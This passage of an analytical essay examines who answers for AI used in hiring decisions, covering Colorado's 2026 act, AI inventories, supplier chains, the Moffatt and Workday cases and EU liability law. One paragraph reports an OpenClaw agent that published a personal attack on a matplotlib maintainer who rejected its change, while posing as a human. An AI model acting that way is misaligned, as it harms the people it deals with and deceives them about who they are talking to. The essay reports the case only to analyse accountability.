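Whether the law covers a transcriber can change quickly, depending on how it is used and what it produces. Colorado's 2026 act exempts a tool used "solely" to summarise, draft or present information, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that this exemption remained in both versions of the draft rules it compared. The act also excludes from "consequential decisions" any use of a tool to summarise information for human review, as long as the tool produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision.

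A word-for-word transcript fits both exemptions. A summary stating that the applicant "seemed unsure about budgets" arguably contains an inference about her that the manager may rely on. If an update adds a rating of the applicant's confidence, the employer has bought nothing new and the recruiter still calls the tool the transcriber, but it plainly loses the exemption.

### Names go out of date and uses are hard to see

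An exemption by product name is simple enough for an employer to apply without a lawyer and for an inspector to check by looking at the screen. It works as long as the name describes what the product does, as it did when spell checkers only compared words with a dictionary. But the name stays the same when the developer adds rewriting, tone advice and scores, so each update can widen the exemption without a vote in the legislature. A developer might even name a new feature with the exemption in mind.

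Lawmakers can try to prevent this by describing the technology, as Colorado did for spreadsheets. But so much software now uses machine learning that such a condition covers harmless features, while still exempting a harmful formula that somebody typed by hand.

A definition based on use avoids both problems, because the employer has to answer for any feature that helps to rank applicants, whatever it is called and however it works. But somebody has to know about the use. The developer of a word processor does not see that a customer sorts job applications by readability score. The human resources director may not know either if a single recruiter started doing it to save time. Applicants have the strongest reason to ask how they were ranked, but they know the least about it.

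Colorado's exemption for chatbots depends partly on what people intend to use them for. A general chatbot is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if its terms of use forbid using it in consequential decisions and nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for that use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) worries that a developer could lose the exemption because a customer secretly intends to use its chatbot for hiring, and asks that only the developer's intention count. This would be fair to the developer. But if a recruiter's intention did not count at all, she could paste sixty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best ten, and the chatbot could still be exempt because its terms forbade this use.

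The 2024 Colorado wording seems the best of these compromises. It exempted ordinary products by name, so most people could ignore the law, but withdrew the exemption when a product became a substantial factor in a decision about someone. An employer therefore couldn't tell from the product alone whether it was exempt, but this would matter only to employers who used a listed product, such as a spell checker, to judge people.

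### What public inventories count

A public inventory of the AI an organisation uses could help people who do not know what to ask about. US federal agencies publish one every year. OMB's guidance for 2025 lets them report twenty common uses collectively, including AI in word processors, but requires a separate entry for each high-impact use. This resembles the condition in Colorado's 2024 act, because an ordinary feature gets simpler treatment until it affects people's rights or safety.

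Agencies reported more than 3,000 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec. The total is a poor measure of how often AI affects people, because it includes AI that is not in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had deployed fewer than half of the uses it listed.

Agencies also differ in how they divide software into inventory entries. The US International Trade Commission lists several writing features of Microsoft 365 Copilot separately, while another agency could report them together. A long inventory may therefore mean that an agency uses a lot of AI, or only that it describes its AI in detail.

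The collective entries are reasonable if the agency knows what its staff do with ordinary tools. The VA's leaders thought of its general chat tools as similar to search engines, but more than half of the shared prompts that inspectors read were clinical. An official filling in the inventory from a list of purchased software would have had no reason to expect this. To find high-impact uses of office software, an agency has to ask its staff or look at a sample of what they do, and repeat this, because people find new uses without telling anyone.

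Even a complete inventory covers an organisation's AI systems rather than individual decisions. A veteran can learn from it that the VA has a voice bot for its call centres, but not whether the bot chose the queue for her call. To learn that, the person affected needs a notice about her own case. Inventories are more useful to journalists, auditors and members of Congress, who can ask why a system is missing or why an agency does not consider it high-impact.

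### Finding AI that arrives in an update

Private employers usually have no duty to publish such a list, but they need one to send the right notices. Many firms already keep a register of the software they have bought, with the supplier, licence and version. An AI feature that arrives in an update does not appear there as a new item. A word processor, for example, is still listed only as a word processor, and nobody has signed a contract for the new feature or asked the legal department to review it.

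For products it already covers, Colorado's 2026 act requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, meaning those likely to change the outputs or the intended use in a way that matters. Developers can do this in public release notes if they notify each deployer directly that the notes are out. They must also keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years, which would let an investigator work out when a feature appeared.

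But these notices cover only updates to ADMT that already influences consequential decisions. If a developer adds a "writing quality" score to a word processor and sells it as general help for writers, the act doesn't require the developer to warn employers. Employers may therefore get no notice of the update they most need to hear about, the one that turns ordinary software into software that can judge people.

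A firm can find more by starting from its decisions instead of its products. It lists everything the decision-maker sees, and then works out which program produced each item and what that program used. For the telephone interview, the result would look like this:

| What somebody uses | What produced it | What it was based on |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Ranking model | Wording score and years of experience |
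| Wording score | Language tool | Transcript |
| Transcript | Speech recogniser in the telephone system | Recording |
| Years of experience | Application form | The applicant's own answer |

A register of AI purchases would include the ranking model and perhaps the language tool, but it would miss the speech recogniser, which the firm bought as part of its telephones. Tracing the rank back to the recording finds all three components. The firm only has to do this for decisions about things like jobs and loans, so it doesn't have to trace most of its software.

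The list goes out of date with the next update. After each major release, the firm could look for new scores, summaries or recommendations on the recruiter's screen, and rerun a few stored applications to see whether the results have changed. Where the supplier allows it, administrators could also keep new AI features switched off until somebody has checked them. None of these steps would find a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot on her own phone. The firm has to ask its recruiters about that, and they are more likely to answer honestly if it offers them an approved tool instead of just forbidding the others.

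Colorado's draft rules gave employers a reason to do this work. According to Fisher Phillips, an employer that deployed a tool would break the rules if it could not explain how the tool had influenced a decision, how it had used the person's data, and the main reasons for an adverse result. The employer would have to get those reasons from its supplier or stop using the tool for decisions about jobs in Colorado. This is a strong incentive for tools the employer knows about. But an employer that has never noticed a score in its word processor won't ask the supplier to explain it, and the applicant will get a refusal that does not mention it.

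## Who answers when several companies built the system

An employer that traces a candidate's rank in the telephone interview back to the recording finds a ranking model, a language tool and a speech recogniser. The employer still has to work out which of the companies behind them should answer for the misheard words, and each company can give reasons why someone else should.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

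In her 1996 paper, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum described why it is hard to hold people to account for harm caused by computer systems. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. No single person's error explained the injuries. The programmers had made mistakes, the designers had left out safety hardware that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the reports.

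She concluded that four barriers stop people from holding anyone to account for what computers do. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum herself, summarise them:

- **Many hands:** several people contributed to the outcome, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.
- **Bugs:** developers treat software errors as unavoidable and therefore as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor.
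- **Ownership without liability:** companies claim property rights in their software but use licence terms to refuse responsibility for what it does.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning strengthens all four barriers. Developers build models from datasets, labels and toolkits that other people made, so more people have a hand in each system. Bugs also become harder to define. An ordinary bug makes a program do something its programmer did not intend, but a trained model makes some mistakes even when its code works perfectly. The developer can then describe a wrong refusal as part of the expected error rate.

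It is a weak excuse that nobody could have predicted which applicants a ranking model would get wrong. If a firm knows that its model ranks about 5% of people wrongly, it can expect about three mistakes among sixty applicants. The firm chose to accept those mistakes, and a forum can ask it to justify that choice.

### A chain in which no company sees the whole

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem of many hands has changed since the 1990s. At that time, a vendor usually combined components into one finished product. Today companies often rent components that run on another company's servers. Each supplier keeps control of its own part, and data passes between suppliers whenever somebody uses the product.

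The telephone interview could easily involve seven companies:

| Company | What it contributes | What it knows about the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The decision | The rank and who was invited |
| Telephone company | The telephone system, with speech recognition | That the employer records calls |
| Speech company | The recogniser, which the telephone company rents | Audio from one of the telephone company's customers |
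| Maker of the language tool | Instructions for scoring the wording | The transcript and the score |
| AI company | The language model that follows those instructions | A request to grade some text |
| Maker of the ranking model | The two weights | Wording scores and years of experience |
| Cloud provider | The computers that several of the others use | How much computing each customer buys |

A company can usually see only one or two steps along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call its "accountability horizon". The speech company may have figures showing that its recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents, but it doesn't know that anyone uses the recogniser for job interviews. The employer knows about the interviews but has never heard of the speech company. A proper risk assessment needs both facts, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that laws based on risk management suit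 such chains.

Testing each component separately also makes the whole system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the recogniser, the language tool and the ranking model each handle 95% of applicants correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are correct for 0.95³, or about 86%, of applicants, so about one in seven is affected by at least one error, although every supplier can truthfully claim 95% accuracy. An employer that notices an odd result may be unable to tell which component caused it.

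Contracts also make it harder to hold companies to account. The software vendors Nissenbaum described sold copies of their programs and disclaimed liability for them. A company that rents out its software can also disclaim liability, and it can change or withdraw the service later. Small customers usually have to accept its standard terms.

EU data protection law makes a "controller" answer for how personal data is used, while a "processor" acts on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even when they use customers' data to improve their own products. The employer would then be the controller and have to answer for a recogniser it cannot inspect. The EU's Court of Justice looks at who has control in practice, regardless of the contract's wording, but a regulator or a claimant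 has to raise the issue first.

The court has also ruled that people may ask who received their personal data. The rejected applicant could use this right to get a list of the companies that received her recording. But if the employer doesn't know who they are, it may be allowed to name only categories, such as "IT service providers".

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act because a customer who used a general AI service for a high-risk purpose could become responsible for how somebody else had trained it. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply. The EU has postponed this requirement, which mostly exempts suppliers of free and open-source components.

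### Is the lack of accountability built in?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability, meaning that it is built into the arrangement. They compare the role of the accountable actor to that of a company director. Expertise alone does not make someone a director, because an institution has to confer the status. If no institution has made anyone answerable for a system, or if the only candidate is the system itself, a forum has nobody to question.

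Nguyen and colleagues drew up 20 conditions of this kind from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned each into a question. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent had submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used an identity that made it look human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions.

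That count is a poor measure of how bad the case was. Two of the questions are whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand consequences, and ordinary software such as a spell checker would fail both. The researchers also concede that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the total.

The main claim is also narrower than the phrase "regardless of effort" implies. Nguyen and colleagues mean effort within an existing arrangement, which a new law or contract would change. They place the conditions on a scale from those that existing measures can fix to those that nothing can, and they count Nissenbaum's four barriers as fixable. The condition nobody can fix is that an AI system cannot feel remorse or understand a punishment, but this matters little under Bovens's definition, where the actor is a person or an organisation. In the OpenClaw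 case, there was a responsible person all along, and a rule requiring agents to carry a registered owner's name would have given the maintainer someone to complain to.

Nguyen and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that technical improvements will not be enough. Version records can show which recogniser produced the transcript, and an audit can show how often it makes mistakes, but neither obliges any of the seven companies to answer the applicant. Some companies also benefit from the confusion and have no reason to end it. The interviews also showed that people who build AI systems often do not know that standards for their work exist, a practical problem that the 15 papers missed. Records and audits can remove much of the uncertainty about what happened, but a law or court ruling is still needed to establish who answers for it.

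### An airline and its chatbot

Courts have readily rejected the excuse that a computer was to blame. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim.

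In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

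The tribunal did not need to know who had built the chatbot or why it made the mistake, since Air Canada had chosen to let it answer customers. If the airline thought its supplier was at fault, it could make its own claim against the supplier. The decision does not bind other courts, but the same approach would suit many longer supply chains.

Moffatt's case was unusually easy to prove because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A rejected job applicant rarely has anything similar. She also has to show more than a wrong statement, since an employer may turn people down for bad reasons as long as they are legal.

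### Is a software vendor the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he began to suspect that a machine was rejecting him when one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

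Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the whole case on that ground. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, but that the law could treat it as an employer if it had screened applicants as its customers' agent. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

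The agency theory helps someone rejected by a hundred employers that share a vendor. Without it, she would have to sue each employer separately, and each could blame the software. But Lin decided only that the claim could proceed. By late November 2026, no court had ruled on whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its tools discriminate.

The parties are now arguing about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday's tools apply the same screening logic for every employer, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast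 by the law firm Duane Morris.

On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the existing group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The lawsuit concerns three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday argues that two companies built the features using different training data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them.

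In effect, Workday is using the problem of many hands as a legal defence. The defence has some merit, because results can differ a lot between positions even with a single vendor, as the pymetrics records showed. But it favours the company with the most complicated product. Workday also argues that nobody has proved its tools assessed most of the applications, but an applicant cannot know this without records that Workday and its customers hold.

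If Lin agrees with Workday, the people who joined the age claim can still sue individually. Few of them would if the plaintiffs are right that the expense and complexity of the case make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Lin plans a hearing on the proposed classes in March 2027.

### How Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's 2026 act, Senate Bill 26-189, settles some of what the Workday case leaves open. Both developers and deployers can be liable when a covered system contributes to unlawful discrimination, and the court divides the fault according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Using an automated system is not a defence.

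The act also voids any contract clause that makes one side pay for discrimination the other side caused through its own acts. A vendor therefore cannot use its standard terms to pass the whole cost of its own biased model to a small employer.

The treatment of components is the weak point. A company that makes a component for use in a covered system counts as a developer, but not if someone builds the component into such a system without the company's "actual knowledge". In the telephone interview, probably neither the telephone company nor the speech company would count as a developer.

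Requiring actual knowledge is fair to a supplier that had no way of knowing how its product was used. But it also rewards suppliers for not asking, because a company that never asks what its customers do with the transcripts will rarely have that knowledge. The same act sets a stricter test for updates, which developers must warn deployers about if they know "or reasonably should know" that the changes matter. If that test applied to components, a speech company that sold to recruitment firms could not plead ignorance. An employer can also give its suppliers actual knowledge by telling them in writing how it uses their products, although a general speech recogniser might still fall outside the act if nobody marketed, configured or contracted for it as part of a hiring system.

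Dividing the fault can also leave the applicant with less than the court awarded. Suppose a court awards her $60,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the employer, 40% to the maker of the language tool and 10% to the maker of the ranking model. If the maker of the language tool has gone bankrupt, she may lose its $24,000 share. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full sum from the employer, which would then bear the loss. The Colorado act does not create such liability but leaves it in place where existing law provides for it.

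### Software as a defective product

The European Union has chosen joint and several liability for defective products. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the directive applies to products that come onto the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and also covers components. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

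If an AI scribe transcribes a dose incorrectly during a medical appointment and a patient receives too much of a drug, she could claim against the scribe's manufacturer. If the fault lay in the scribe's built-in speech recogniser, she could also claim the full amount from the recogniser's maker. That company could avoid liability by proving that its component was sound and that the scribe's design caused the fault. Showing that it didn't know about the scribe would not be enough, though it might be in Colorado.

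The directive also deals with secrecy and complexity, in three steps:

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to prove the opposite.

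This is probably the most complete legal answer so far to the problem of many hands, because the patient can claim without first finding out which company made the mistake. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, not discrimination or the loss of a job.

A second law would have helped with those. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, with similar rules on disclosure and presumptions, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant in the EU can still use equality law, which moves the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts are hard to get when the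 evidence is spread across seven companies.

### The recruiter who takes the blame

When no company is clearly accountable, an employee may take the blame and become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe a valve had closed, but the light showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The valve was stuck open, and the operators received much of the blame.

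The recruiter in the telephone interview is in a similar position. She can tell from a rank on her screen that the software finished its calculation, but not whether it recognized the applicant's words correctly. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday as saying that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That may accurately describe the contract, but a recruiter who sees only a ranked list controls very little of the process.

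Colorado's act usefully defines what real control would require. People can request "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome, and the reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence rather than default to the system's output, and must know the output's purpose and limitations, what kinds of data went into it and which factors mattered most.

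In the telephone interview, the primary evidence is the recording, so a reviewer who followed the definition would listen to it and could find the misheard words. The time required seems manageable. If each of the fifty rejected applicants has a twenty-minute recording, listening to all of them takes about 17 hours, but if one in ten asks for a review, it takes less than two.

The definition applies only to reviews that somebody requests, so applicants who don't ask get no benefit. The recruiter who makes the original decision can still rely on the rank alone. An employer that has deleted the recording can still comply, because the reviewer need only consider the available evidence.

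An employer could also appoint a reviewer who meets every condition on paper but has only three minutes for each case. She would then take the blame for errors she had too little time to catch. One way to check is to mix old cases with known transcription errors with the real ones and count how many of those errors she corrects. If she misses most of them, the employer should have to answer for the time and information it gave her.
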